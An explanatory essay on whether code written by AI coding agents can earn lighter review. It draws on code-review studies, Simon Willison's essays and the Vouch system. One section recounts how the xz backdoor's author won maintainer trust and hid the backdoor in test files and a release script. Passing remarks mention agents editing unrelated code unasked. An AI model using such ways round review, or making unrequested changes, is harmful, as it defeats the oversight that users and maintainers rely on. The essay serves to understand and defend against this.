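# Trusting AI-written code without reading every line

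## What code review does and why newcomers get more of it

In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a proposed change to software before the project accepts it. Many companies, perhaps most, do this in some form, as do many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The most demanding version is line-by-line review, in which a person reads every changed line. Teams may read slowly through the work of a programmer who joined last week but skim the work of a colleague whose changes have been reliable for years. AI systems now write a large share of new code, and they write it faster than people can read it. Programmers have therefore begun to ask whether an AI can earn the same lighter review, which depends partly on what review is for.

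### The life of a change

In a small, invented example, an online shop rejects discount codes typed in lower-case letters. A programmer adds a line that converts the customer's entry to capitals before the program looks it up, and writes a test to check that typing "spring10" gives the discount. The programmer does this on a branch, a separate copy of the program's code, so the change hasn't reached the shop's customers yet.

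The programmer then opens a pull request, which proposes the change and shows colleagues the lines added and removed. GitHub, a code-hosting site, puts the description, discussion, changed lines and results of automatic checks on one page, according to its *About pull requests*. Those checks come from continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. In the shop's case, the tests pass.

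Next a reviewer looks at the change, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for corrections. At Google, according to a book by its engineers, approval is a tag, "looks good to me", and by default one is enough. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed the logs of about 9 million changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed the process in under four hours. Over 80% needed at most one round of corrections.

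After approval, the programmer merges the change into the main code and the company releases it. Suppose a few discount codes that the shop issued to partner firms years ago contain lower-case letters. The new line capitalises what customers type, so the lookup fails for these codes and customers complain. The team then reverts the change, which means removing it after it was accepted. Engineers at Google can create a revert in seconds, but it still needs a review and can break code that has since come to depend on the change. A revert also doesn't bring back customers who gave up on their orders.

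The author in such a story is increasingly a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and revises code on its own from an instruction. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from the same survey, in which developers estimated the share themselves (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). By GitHub's own count, agents drafted 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40%, or 110 million, in September (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

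None of these numbers measures how much of the code a person read. Some people practice vibe coding, which means making software by instructing an AI without looking at the code it writes.

### What review is for

Formal code review began as a way to find faults. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a process of planning, preparation, group inspection, rework and follow-up. It was expensive and required meetings, so not everyone adopted it, and lighter review through software tools has largely replaced it. Finding faults is still the first reason people give for reviewing code.

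Code review does more than catch bugs. A reviewer who reads a change learns how that part of the system works, so the knowledge isn't lost when one employee leaves. Review also keeps a design coherent. Code is harder to change when developers have solved the same problem in different ways, and a reviewer can insist on the way the team has already chosen. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit.

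Review also makes the approver answerable for a change, along with the person who wrote it. At Google, one of the approvals must come from an owner of that part of the code, who asks, among other things, whether the team has the expertise to maintain the new code.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird interviewed 17 developers and testers and watched them review real changes. They sorted 570 review comments from 200 randomly chosen discussion threads into categories by hand. Then they surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

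Of the 873 programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their top motivation, and 39% ranked code improvement first, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of unused code. Another 17% put better solutions first, 9% team awareness and 8% knowledge transfer. (These add up to more than 100%, so some respondents seem to have ranked several first.) But only 78 of the 570 comments, or 14%, concerned defects, the fourth most common of nine categories. Code improvements were the most common at 29%, followed by questions and answers about what the change meant. Most of the defect comments dealt with small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five dealt with security.

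The 14% is a share of comments, and Bacchelli and Bird did not count the faults that reviewers missed, so the figure doesn't show what fraction of faults review catches. Their sample also left out threads with a single comment. There was no record of the conversations reviewers often had with the author in person, or of the errors an author fixed because a colleague was about to look.

Still, other studies show the same pattern. An online textbook page, *Modern Code Review*, reports that 14% to 25% of comments point out functional defects across studies of Microsoft, Google and open-source projects. When Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 Google engineers about a change they had recently put through review, two said the comments had found a bug.

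People draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites it in arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection, because if human reviewers rarely find deep faults, little is lost when they stop looking. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, treats the low share of defect comments as a reason to doubt that machine reviewers are a full replacement, because catching bugs was never most of what review did. Osmani's argument is more convincing here. Evidence that reviewers devote their comments to design and explanation is weak support for dropping them, unless something else takes over that work.

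Bacchelli and Bird say reviewers find so few deep faults because they often do not understand the change well enough. Programmers in the survey said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other aim of review. Of those programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. In the invented shop, whoever set up the partner codes would probably have questioned the new line, but a reviewer who had never heard of the codes would have seen a sensible fix with a passing test.

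### Why a newcomer's code gets a closer reading

When a new programmer submits a first change, the reviewers don't know how good the programmer is, because they have no record of how many of that person's earlier changes proved faulty. Skill is only part of the worry, because much of what makes a change safe depends on local knowledge. An excellent programmer in their first week would capitalise the partner codes too, because they wouldn't yet know that the codes exist. The team also wants to teach newcomers, since a comment that takes a few minutes may prevent the same mistake in the next fifty changes.

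Google's rules require some of this extra review. A senior engineer who owns a piece of code, and whom the company has certified in its programming language, needs only one other engineer's agreement to change it. According to Google, an intern can submit the same change but must also get a certified owner's approval. Newcomers also get more comments. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers in their first year typically receive more than twice as many per change as their longer-serving colleagues. They suspect that reviewers have fewer questions as authors get to know the code. Teaching seems to account for much of the rest of the difference. According to a reader's summary of *Modern code review*, the interviewed engineers associated new team members' changes with education and upholding norms, and mentioned accident prevention for other teammates' changes.

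Outside companies, newcomers' code gets closer review much less regularly. Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018), in *Code review for newcomers*, compared reviews in 60 active open-source projects, 20 each from the Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt families. They counted as a newcomer anyone making one of their first three contributions to a project. In most Eclipse and Qt projects, the number of comments did not differ between newcomers and other contributors. In 14 of the 20 OpenStack projects newcomers got fewer comments, and in 13 their reviewers were less experienced.

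In all three families, though, projects merged newcomers' changes 12% to 19% less often than other people's. Eclipse, for example, merged 70% of newcomers' changes and 87% of everyone else's. Kovalenko and Bacchelli did not examine what the changes contained, and newcomers may submit trivial changes more often, which need little comment. Still, the result limits the claim that newcomers get more review. A company has reason to spend time reading and correcting the work of someone it has hired, whereas an open-source project can just reject a stranger's change.

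Where teams do read newcomers' code more closely, most of their reasons for doing so fade over time. Each change that holds up in use gives reviewers a little more evidence of the author's skill. Authors also learn the system, but only the parts they work on, so a veteran who moves to an unfamiliar part is effectively new again. They need less teaching as they make fewer mistakes. But even a senior engineer at Google needs one approval. However good the author is, colleagues still have to learn what changed, and someone besides the author has to answer for it.

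This scheme doesn't quite fit an AI author. An agent can produce more changes in a month than a new employee does in a year, so reviewers can learn how skilled it is quickly if someone counts its faults. But Osmani points out that a coding model does not reliably give the same answer twice, and its maker may soon replace it with another.

Local knowledge is harder to judge. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (December 2025), ezyang, a developer of the machine-learning library PyTorch, wrote that language models have no memory and must rediscover the system each time they run. A reader replied that teams can now keep standing instructions and stored notes for their agents. Such notes would help with the partner codes if someone had thought to write them down.

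Language models tend to write overly defensive code, with guards against situations that cannot arise. When ezyang finds this in a colleague's AI-written pull request, the review comment is meant to teach the colleague, who either thought the code was acceptable or didn't look at it. If the two agree on what the system guarantees, the colleague can have the AI fix such problems without a reviewer. Ideally, ezyang would trust colleagues the way one trusts long-time senior teammates, whose low-level decisions a reviewer can assume are sound. Whether an AI can earn that kind of trust is an open question.

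### No review, machine review and partial reading

When people say that nobody reads the code any more, they may mean one of three practices. In the first, the author or the author's agent puts the change into use without any review, so whoever runs the program is the first to examine it. People who vibe code for themselves usually work this way.

Machines can also review code. A second AI system, or an older kind of program that searches code for known mistakes, examines the change and comments on it. This counts as code review because something other than the author examines the change. The important question is whether the machine may also approve it. Osmani reports that at the AI company Anthropic, an automated reviewer runs on nearly every pull request, but only a person can approve one.

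The remaining practice is review by a person who does not read every line, which written guidance has generally discouraged. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers to read every line changed. Google's guide for reviewers sets the same general rule, though it lets them scan data files and generated code. But Google has long allowed partial reading in practice. A code owner who gives the second approval can leave the details of each line to the first reviewer and consider whether the change belongs in their code. And when a program makes the same edit in hundreds of places, Google asks reviewers to raise only concerns specific to their own code, because other engineers have already reviewed the process that generates the edits. That reasoning only partly applies to coding agents, since an agent may handle the same edit differently in two places.

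A reviewer who reads this way can still reject the change and is still responsible for approving it. They might read only the description and the test for the discount fix, then ask whether every code the shop has ever issued is in capitals before approving it.

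## The argument that an AI can be trusted like a proven team

Simon Willison helped create Django, a toolkit for building websites, and has blogged about programming since 2002. In a note of 11 October 2025, he suspected that people who work well with coding agents learn to sense when they don't need to read the code closely (Willison, 2025). He gave no rule for judging this, and added that the idea felt "deeply uncomfortable".

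Four days earlier, in *Vibe engineering* (2025), he had proposed a name for the work of experienced programmers who use AI but stay "proudly and confidently accountable for the software they produce". It is hard to see how someone can stay accountable for code they haven't read. By February 2026 he had a comparison that made him a little more comfortable. He described it on stage in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), and at greater length on 6 May in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026).

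In that essay Willison admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, "even for my production level stuff", meaning software in real use, and that he feels guilty about it. What helps is remembering his time as an engineering manager at larger companies. He doesn't set the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Willison would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code. He would read the documentation, resize some images, and open the code only if something seemed wrong.
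2. This is reasonable because the team has built good software in the past.
3. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, keeps getting routine tasks right. Willison's example is a JSON API endpoint, a web address from which other programs can fetch data. The agent writes the database query, the tests and the documentation, and he expects all of it to work.
4. So the agent's routine code can also go unread until something seems wrong.

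Willison describes the last step as something he has started doing, and he raises several of the objections himself. He has never minded unread code in a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, so the argument matters for software that other people depend on.

### What stands behind the team's service

The first premise describes how most programmers work, and they could hardly work otherwise. But by the time Willison uses the image-resizing service, a colleague of whoever wrote it has probably reviewed it, and other teams have sent it pictures, some of them enormous or damaged, and complained when it failed. An endpoint that an agent wrote this morning has not had any users yet.

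Later in the essay, he similarly writes that a hundred commits (saved changes), a good introduction and plenty of tests used to show that a project's author had taken care. Now he can produce all of that in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking, even at his own projects, whether the result is any good. So he now values use more than tests and documentation. He would much rather have a vibe-coded tool that its maker has used every day for two weeks than one an agent has just produced. Likewise, he wouldn't want a company's customer database system until at least two other giant enterprises had used it successfully for six months.

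This weakens the comparison, because part of what looked like trust in the team was trust in the service's earlier users. Agent-written code can acquire users too, but the first ones have no earlier users to rely on. Use also exposes only some faults. Two weeks of resizing holiday photos will show whether the pictures come out the right size, but probably won't show what happens when a stranger uploads a file designed to break the program.

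In Heavybit's *Ep. #9, The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*, the podcast episode on which the essay draws, interviewer Joe Ruscio made a point in the agent's favour. He asked how many people at a large company ever looked at a given piece of important code. Perhaps one person wrote it, another approved it carelessly, and both have since left. If so, trust in a proven service may depend less on careful reading of its code than it seems, and more on years of use.

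### Reputation and blame

The second premise omits one of Willison's two reasons for trusting the team. He trusts it because it has built good software before, and because building something bad would damage its members' professional reputations. A reputation helps other people predict the team's next piece of work from its past work. The team also doesn't want to lose that reputation, so it has a reason to be careful even where nobody will check. An agent can have a record, but it has nothing to lose. "Claude Code does not have a professional reputation!" Willison writes, and it can't take accountability for what it has done. When Ruscio remarked that models readily apologise for their mistakes, Willison replied that this told him nothing.

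Philosophers disagree about whether the missing half matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes risk-assessment views, on which trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. On these views, a good enough record would be all an agent needs to be trusted. Russell Hardin holds that trustworthy people look after your interests because they want to keep their relationship with you, which is close to Willison's picture of the team. Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how people can react when it fails. They can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by an alarm clock that breaks. By this test, Willison trusts the team but only relies on Claude Code.

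Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can also trust objects. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. The same description fits a programmer who has stopped opening the agent's files, whether or not stopping is wise. When deciding whether to trust an old rope, Nguyen's climber asks what that particular rope has been through and doesn't consider the manufacturer's good intentions.

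For a company, the practical question is who is responsible when the code fails. In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), the programmer Mark Seemann argues that it will be the engineer. Nobody can hold a language model accountable, its maker will probably say that it never intended people to use the system without supervision, and a manager will say that the engineer was paid to understand the technology. Seemann's example is James Robert Liang, an engineer sentenced to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which did not involve AI. The law may be less settled. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller would be liable for a fault in code that no person had read. Vendors still sell such software under the same "AS IS" disclaimers as before.

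Programmers say they look for a person behind an agent's work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI's pull requests less. For these pull requests, respondents put less weight on the author's track record and more on the expertise of whoever had prompted the AI. When the author was an AI, 29% said unclear ownership was a reason to stop and ask for more information, compared with 15% when the author was a person. These are self-reports. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no statistically supported effect.

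ezyang, whose contrast between senior teammates and models without memory came up earlier, gives a reason to look for that person. The team's job is to maintain a shared idea of what the system should do, which such a model can't carry from one change to the next by itself. When an agent proposes a fix that ezyang doesn't understand, the remedy is to make it try again until the change is obviously correct. Willison, by contrast, leaves the image resizer's code closed until it misbehaves.

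Willison accepts that a person has to answer for the code. He wrote in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025) that accountability is "your job as the human in the loop". This undermines the comparison more than anything else does, because if he answers for what the agent writes, he is in the position of the image-resizing team, not its customer. His own users are the customers, and they don't read the code partly because they assume that somebody on the team has.

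### What the record covers

Willison's confidence in the agent is narrower than the third premise implies. In the February talk he said that Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was the first to earn his trust, and only for classes of problem he had already seen it tackle. This is normal, since people also trust each other in particular matters, as they trust a plumber with the pipes. On the podcast he said that the turning point came in November 2025, and that a coding agent has since given him working code "9 out of 10 times".

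He also has ways to check the work without reading it. He starts every session by showing the agent how to run the tests, and has it write each new test before the code. Then he has it start the program and call the new endpoint, which often turns up bugs that the tests missed. He finds that agents closely copy the patterns in existing code, so a tidy project makes their output easier to predict.

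Even so, if Willison doesn't read the code, his record of the agent's work counts only the faults that became visible. Suppose an agent writes an endpoint that returns a customer's past orders but never checks who is asking for them. The tests pass, the orders appear on the screen, and Willison counts another success. Someone reading the query might have noticed the missing check. Similarly, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes developers who place high trust in their AI assistants despite having little evidence of the assistants' competence in security.

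Willison makes an exception for such cases. He told Ruscio that he reviews anything "security adjacent", and that recognising such code is a skill that takes years to develop. The essay omits this exception, though it limits the argument considerably. An endpoint that runs a database query is routine if the data is public, but falls under his exception if the data is private.

Success on routine tasks may not carry over to unusual ones either. A person's abilities tend to be correlated, so colleagues can guess from a programmer's endpoints how well that programmer would handle payments. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a human author's strengths and weaknesses can be learned, whereas a language model's are "stochastic and uneven". A hundred good endpoints from a model are therefore weaker evidence about its first unusual one than the same record from a person would be.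 Even when the request is routine, the agent may also have edited something unrelated, which Willison would discover only by looking.

A track record also applies only to a particular model. Willison had built up trust in Claude 4.6 when version 4.7 came out, and he wondered how long it would take him to trust the new one not to make strange mistakes. He would have to start counting clean changes again, and how many would be enough is a statistical question.

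### Normalization of deviance

Willison seems most troubled by an objection about himself. Each time a model writes the right code without close monitoring, he says, he becomes more likely to "trust it at the wrong moment in the future and get burned". He calls this normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a risky shortcut because it has not yet caused harm. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Seals in the booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights without an accident, and people at NASA had grown used to the damage. In an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, Willison predicted that AI would have its own Challenger disaster because people use these systems in increasingly unsafe ways.

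Each time the agent writes another endpoint and nothing goes wrong, the event is evidence both for the third premise and of the danger. It should reassure someone only if a fault would have come to light. If Willison had read the code, or if a mistake would have broken the page at once, a clean result is evidence of skill. Otherwise it may only mean that nobody has noticed a fault yet. The two cases feel alike to the developer, so an intuition about when to skip reading the code is hard to rely on.

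The programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber thinks the slide into not reviewing AI-written code is nearly inevitable. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) quotes Willison's "golden rule", published slightly more than a year before the May essay, that he would not commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else. Lemmer-Webber admires his honesty about how far he has moved since, but finds the speed of the change alarming. The bobsled stands for having less control than you feel you have. People start by using AI as a fancy autocomplete, then let agents write the code and promise to review it, and eventually stop reviewing. They stop because reading everything gives up most of the time that the agent saved.

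*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which people with more practice in Claude Code more often let it act without asking permission, but also interrupt it more often. Experienced users seem to replace one kind of supervision with another. Interrupting an agent isn't the same as reading what it wrote, though, so Lemmer-Webber could accept this finding and still be right about the reading.

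### Code that hides its mistakes

Lemmer-Webber's evidence that plausible code is hard to check comes from a test that predates coding agents. Ka-Ping Yee built a small voting program for a dissertation on voting machines. Yee and David Wagner then planted an easy, a medium and a hard bug in it, each of which an insider could have used to influence an election. All three were within about 100 lines, and the four expert reviewers knew where to look but not how many bugs there were. One reviewer found the easy and medium bugs within about 70 minutes. Another found the easy one within two hours, and the other two needed about four. None of them found the hard bug in about 20 hours of combined reading. One of the reviewers, Mark Miller, later told Lemmer-Webber that everyone agreed the bugs were obvious once someone had pointed them out.

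Yee and Wagner chose those bugs to test reviewers, so accidental ones may be easier to find. Diomidis Spinellis, who writes about software engineering, thinks AI's accidental bugs are harder to find than people's. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), Spinellis lists ways programmers go wrong, such as slips, misapplied rules and overloaded memory. A reviewer who thinks about the problem differently will often notice the resulting bug. A language model builds its output from probable next words, so even its faulty code looks plausible. That code lacks the usual warning signs, much as Willison's half-hour project with the beautiful documentation does.

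Spinellis adds that reviewers are bad at judging whether they have understood code. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change won't work. But a reviewer can approve an agent's change that has already passed its tests while wrongly believing they understand it. In one study, people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices like sewing machines and can openers. Other research, on automation in critical work, found that people tend to accept a machine's wrong suggestions and overlook problems it did not flag.

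None of that research was about reading AI-written code, and no measurement supports the claim that a model that picks probable words will produce well-hidden faults. AI code also has some warning signs of its own, such as the needless guards that annoy ezyang. Still, the worry is reasonable, especially about skimming. A quick look catches things that look wrong, so if an agent's mistakes look right, skimmers will feel that they have checked the code but get little of the benefit. Spinellis advises even more vigilance, which may not be enough, since Yee's reviewers were already vigilant.

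Willison (2026) drew a different lesson, writing on 22 August that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". He thinks the skill that matters is instructing agents confidently and then confirming that they made the change correctly, sometimes by reading all of it and sometimes by other means. He cites no evidence, but the voting experiment and the small share of review comments that concern defects both support his view.

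By August, Willison's argument no longer depends on the image-resizing team. In May he left code unread because he trusted its author, but now he does so because he has checked the result some other way, which requires less trust. This is a better argument, provided the other checks test for the problems a reader would have caught. But it covers only validation, and reading code also served another purpose. Armin Ronacher, a programmer Willison quoted in July, points out that having to read a colleague's code and ask about it was slow, but it was also how two people found out whether they still agreed about the system.

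### More trust in the model than in oneself

Thomas Karpiniec, a professional programmer for about 18 years, quotes Willison's confession and goes further in *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026). For a well-specified task, Karpiniec expects OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write code about as neat as their own, with much greater awareness of unusual cases. The model also doesn't get tired and skimp on the tests. For large parts of the job, Karpiniec trusts the model's code "more than my own", and compares this to Waymo's self-driving cars, because at some point the computer makes fewer mistakes than a person doing the same job.

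Comparing agents with people is the right approach, since people's code has faults too, and nobody should hold an agent to a standard that human programmers don't meet. But the comparison requires a count of faults on both sides, and Karpiniec offers only an impression. Even if agents' code had fewer faults on average, that wouldn't show how much damage the remaining faults do.

Even Karpiniec reads some of the code. Karpiniec says the person submitting a change should understand its key parts and skim the rest, partly to check whether the agent has edited an unrelated module. The reviewer can skip the code but has to understand the problem and question their own AI model about the solution, asking, for example, what would happen if a user did something different, or whether it would help to bring the data in earlier. In the invented shop, that kind of question would reveal the old partner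 codes if the reviewer had some reason to ask it. Karpiniec says knowledge of the product is generally outside the model's context.

In a footnote, Karpiniec restricts this argument to software where an error can do only limited damage, and tells anyone building medical devices or aeroplanes not to listen to bloggers. Karpiniec would also be very uncomfortable asking strangers on an open-source project to deal with code that Karpiniec hadn't read in detail.

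### What needs only reliability, and what needs a person

Part of what Willison wants from a proven team is reliability. Whether an agent's next endpoint will return the right data, follow the project's style and come with working tests depends on how often the agent gets such things wrong, not on its motives. A track record is the right kind of evidence for this, whoever the author is, if someone has checked the work closely enough to find faults. A programmer who has read fifty of an agent's endpoints and found them sound has good reason to skim the next one, as long as the model and the kind of task stay the same and a mistake would soon be visible.

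The team's other work needs a person. Someone has to decide whether the data behind an endpoint is private and whether users would accept the risk of leaving the code unread. When the code fails at night, someone has to repair it and explain to customers what happened. An agent can help with the repair, but it loses nothing if the customers leave. Practitioners quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expect people to keep reviewing AI-written code for this reason, and some mention legal exposure.

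But naming a responsible person doesn't make the code better. A programmer who accepts blame for a change they don't understand can apologise or resign, but can't explain what went wrong. Accountability protects users when it gives someone a reason to find out what could go wrong beforehand, and to do that they need either some knowledge of the code or good evidence of how it behaves.

In March 2026 Willison gave programmers a rule for working with colleagues: "Don't file pull requests with code you haven't reviewed yourself." Two months later he was leaving some of his own production code unread. These positions are only just compatible. Colleagues can read a pull request before accepting it, but the people who use Willison's software have no chance to review its code first, so they depend on the checks he makes in place of reading and on him to fix the problems those checks miss.

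## Trust earned by people: commit rights, the xz backdoor and Amazon's sign-off rule

Open-source projects have to decide whose code needs a second reader, often without meeting the author. Anyone can usually propose a change, but only a few people have commit rights, which let them put changes into the main code themselves.

### How contributors earn commit rights

A newcomer typically starts by sending small fixes. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads each fix and merges or rejects it. If the fixes keep working and the contributor answers questions and stays around, the maintainers may grant commit rights. Some projects vote on this, while in others one person decides. A trusted contributor may later get the right to publish releases, the packaged versions that other people install.

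People with commit rights may still have their changes reviewed. Many large projects have a second person approve every change, as Google does. In a small project, though, the only possible reviewer may be an overworked maintainer who granted those rights to get help.

In *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (2000), Audris Mockus and David Weiss used the recorded history of the software for 5ESS, a large telephone switch, to model the chance that a change would cause a failure. Their model included the size of each change, how many parts of the system it touched, whether it fixed a fault or added something new, and several measures of the author's experience. They found that the spread of the change and the author's experience were essential for predicting failures. So a team has good reason to read a beginner's changes closely, and to do the same for a veteran's change if it touches many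 parts of the system.

Experience also affects how reviews go. In *Impact of Developer Reputation on Code Review Outcomes in OSS Projects* (2014), Amiangshu Bosu and Jeffrey Carver used review records from eight popular open-source projects to separate core developers from peripheral ones. Core developers got a first response sooner and were more likely to have their changes accepted. Peripheral developers could wait 2 to 19 times longer for a review to finish. Core developers may write better code, or reviewers may give people they know the benefit of the doubt. Bosu and Carver did not count the faults that got through review, so their results fit both explanations.

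### The xz backdoor

Someone gained commit rights to xz in the ordinary way and used them to attack a large part of the Linux world. Xz is a set of data compression programs that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin, who had designed its file format with others in the 2000s, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed how the attacker won Collin's trust. On 29 October 2021, an unknown person or group using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch. More followed, and they seem fine even in hindsight. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's patches were being merged too slowly, although Collin had already merged four. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in, and Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what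 he could do. Ens replied that the community wanted more and suggested that Collin hand the project over. Many of the email addresses in this campaign never appeared anywhere else on the internet, so they were probably fakes created to get Tan more control.

By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". On 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Tan merged a batch of changes directly. Co-maintainer status allowed Tan to add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan published a first release in March 2023. Two days later, Tan arranged to receive the fault reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs, which put Tan in charge of some of the checks on Tan's own work. In January 2024 Tan also gained control of the project's web page.

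The attack began on 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch. Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, inside files presented as sample data for tests. The project already had many such files, some made by hand, and a reviewer can't read them as ordinary code. Tan then published a release with an extra script that installed the backdoor. On affected machines, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in, through SSH, the standard program for controlling a computer remotely.

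Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how he found the backdoor, though he was not a security researcher and wasn't reviewing xz. Over several weeks he had noticed that SSH logins on some installations of Debian, a version of Linux, were using a lot of processing power, and that a program for detecting memory errors was reporting them. With the new xz installed, the time for a failed login rose from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to the xz project itself and published a warning on 29 March. Luckily, the Linux versions that had adopted the bad releases were mostly still in testing.

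Closer reading might not have prevented this. Freund pointed out that no test in the first bad release used the new test files, so a second reviewer could have asked what they were for. But the script that activated the backdoor was only in the packaged release, so someone who read every changed line in the project's public code would never have seen it. Tan also disabled a security feature by slipping a subtle typo into a different change. That change lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo, though Tan may have forged his name.

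After the discovery, Arch Linux began building xz from the public code instead of the packaged release. This removes one place to hide malicious code, no matter who the maintainer is, but it would not expose anything malicious that a maintainer put in the public code itself.

Tan's record was genuine, and Collin's conclusion about Tan's ability was reasonable. But such a record is little evidence of intent, because an attacker has as much reason as an honest volunteer to send good patches, at least until they get the access they want. Fear of losing a reputation did not protect the project either, because nobody knew who Jia Tan was. Similarly, an AI author's clean record is good evidence that it can write sound code, but weak evidence about how it would use more access.

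### When a polished pull request stops showing skill

Tan spent two years on useful work, but a newcomer's coding agent can now produce a tidy pull request within minutes, whether or not the newcomer has looked at it. Maintainers can therefore learn much less about a stranger from polished work than they used to.

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, known for the company HashiCorp and the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, presented it as a response to a flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests. A project that uses it can refuse changes from people unless a trusted contributor has vouched for them. Contributors vouch for people by commenting on the project's pages, and can also "denounce" someone, which effectively blocks them. According to the project's own description, copied by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the small effort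 needed to submit a change is no longer a basis for trust. Each project decides who qualifies and what a vouched person may do.

This protects maintainers' time, but it would have done little against Jia Tan. Strangers like Jigar Kumar could not have vouched for anyone, which is an improvement, but Collin would surely have vouched for Tan. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that projects can also combine their lists, so that one project can see whether another already trusts a contributor. This saves honest programmers from having to earn trust from scratch in every project, but it would also have spread Collin's mistake to other projects.

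Vouching is one answer to a problem many reviewers recognise. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how reviewers decide which AI-authored pull requests deserve attention, apparently based on the same survey as the group's findings on trust. About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 61% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, though most of them considered it minor.

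Few respondents wanted to shut newcomers out. They could choose several answers when asked how they handle a suspected AI-assisted "drive-by", a one-off change from a stranger who may not come back. Of the respondents, 56% said they would have the contributor show that they understood the change before review, 38% wanted the person to discuss the problem with the project first, and 33% applied a stricter standard than for established contributors. Only 13% would close a pull request because it looked like unedited AI output.

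Newcomers convinced reviewers by how they behaved during the review. About 82% of reviewers gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first comments, and 81% to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me". Only 23% gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile. An answer to a reviewer's question about a change is still harder to fake than the change itself, though a contributor can paste the question into an agent and send back its answer. Questioning contributors also takes up some of the reviewer's time, which the project was trying to save.

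Reviewers also triage AI-authored pull requests before reading them in detail. Two-thirds required the automatic tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. They most often postponed pull requests with vague, generic AI-written descriptions. Next came very large pull requests that the author hadn't split up and those that changed behaviour without adding tests. Only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria to all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

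Rahman and colleagues then asked whether respondents would accept various changes without further explanation if the automatic tests had passed. For minor cleanup, 86% were likely to accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. For refactoring, which reorganises code without intending to change its behaviour, the figures were 52% and 20%. Caution about refactoring is sensible, because tests often can't confirm that a large reorganisation has changed nothing. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%, so most reviewers wanted an explanation whether a person or an AI had written the change.

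These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about people always came first, and the question about AI put more emphasis on a human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper limits. The group's labelling experiment, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. The survey is better evidence of what reviewers consider reasonable than of what they do when they are busy.

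Most of those who discussed whether stricter treatment is fair thought it depended on who had done the work. One reviewer objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Of 128 usable answers about differences in effort, 57% described giving more time and explanation to contributors who had visibly put in effort themselves, and 45% said that a pull request with little sign of human work felt like a document to audit. (An answer could fit more than one theme.) About 17% said that the tool shouldn't matter and that reviewers should judge only quality and ownership.

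Requiring every contributor to explain and test a change is fairer than guessing who used AI, because an honest newcomer can meet the requirement. A drawback is that a beginner who used an agent and wanted to learn might get a checklist instead of long educational comments, which some respondents had stopped writing on what looked like unedited AI output.

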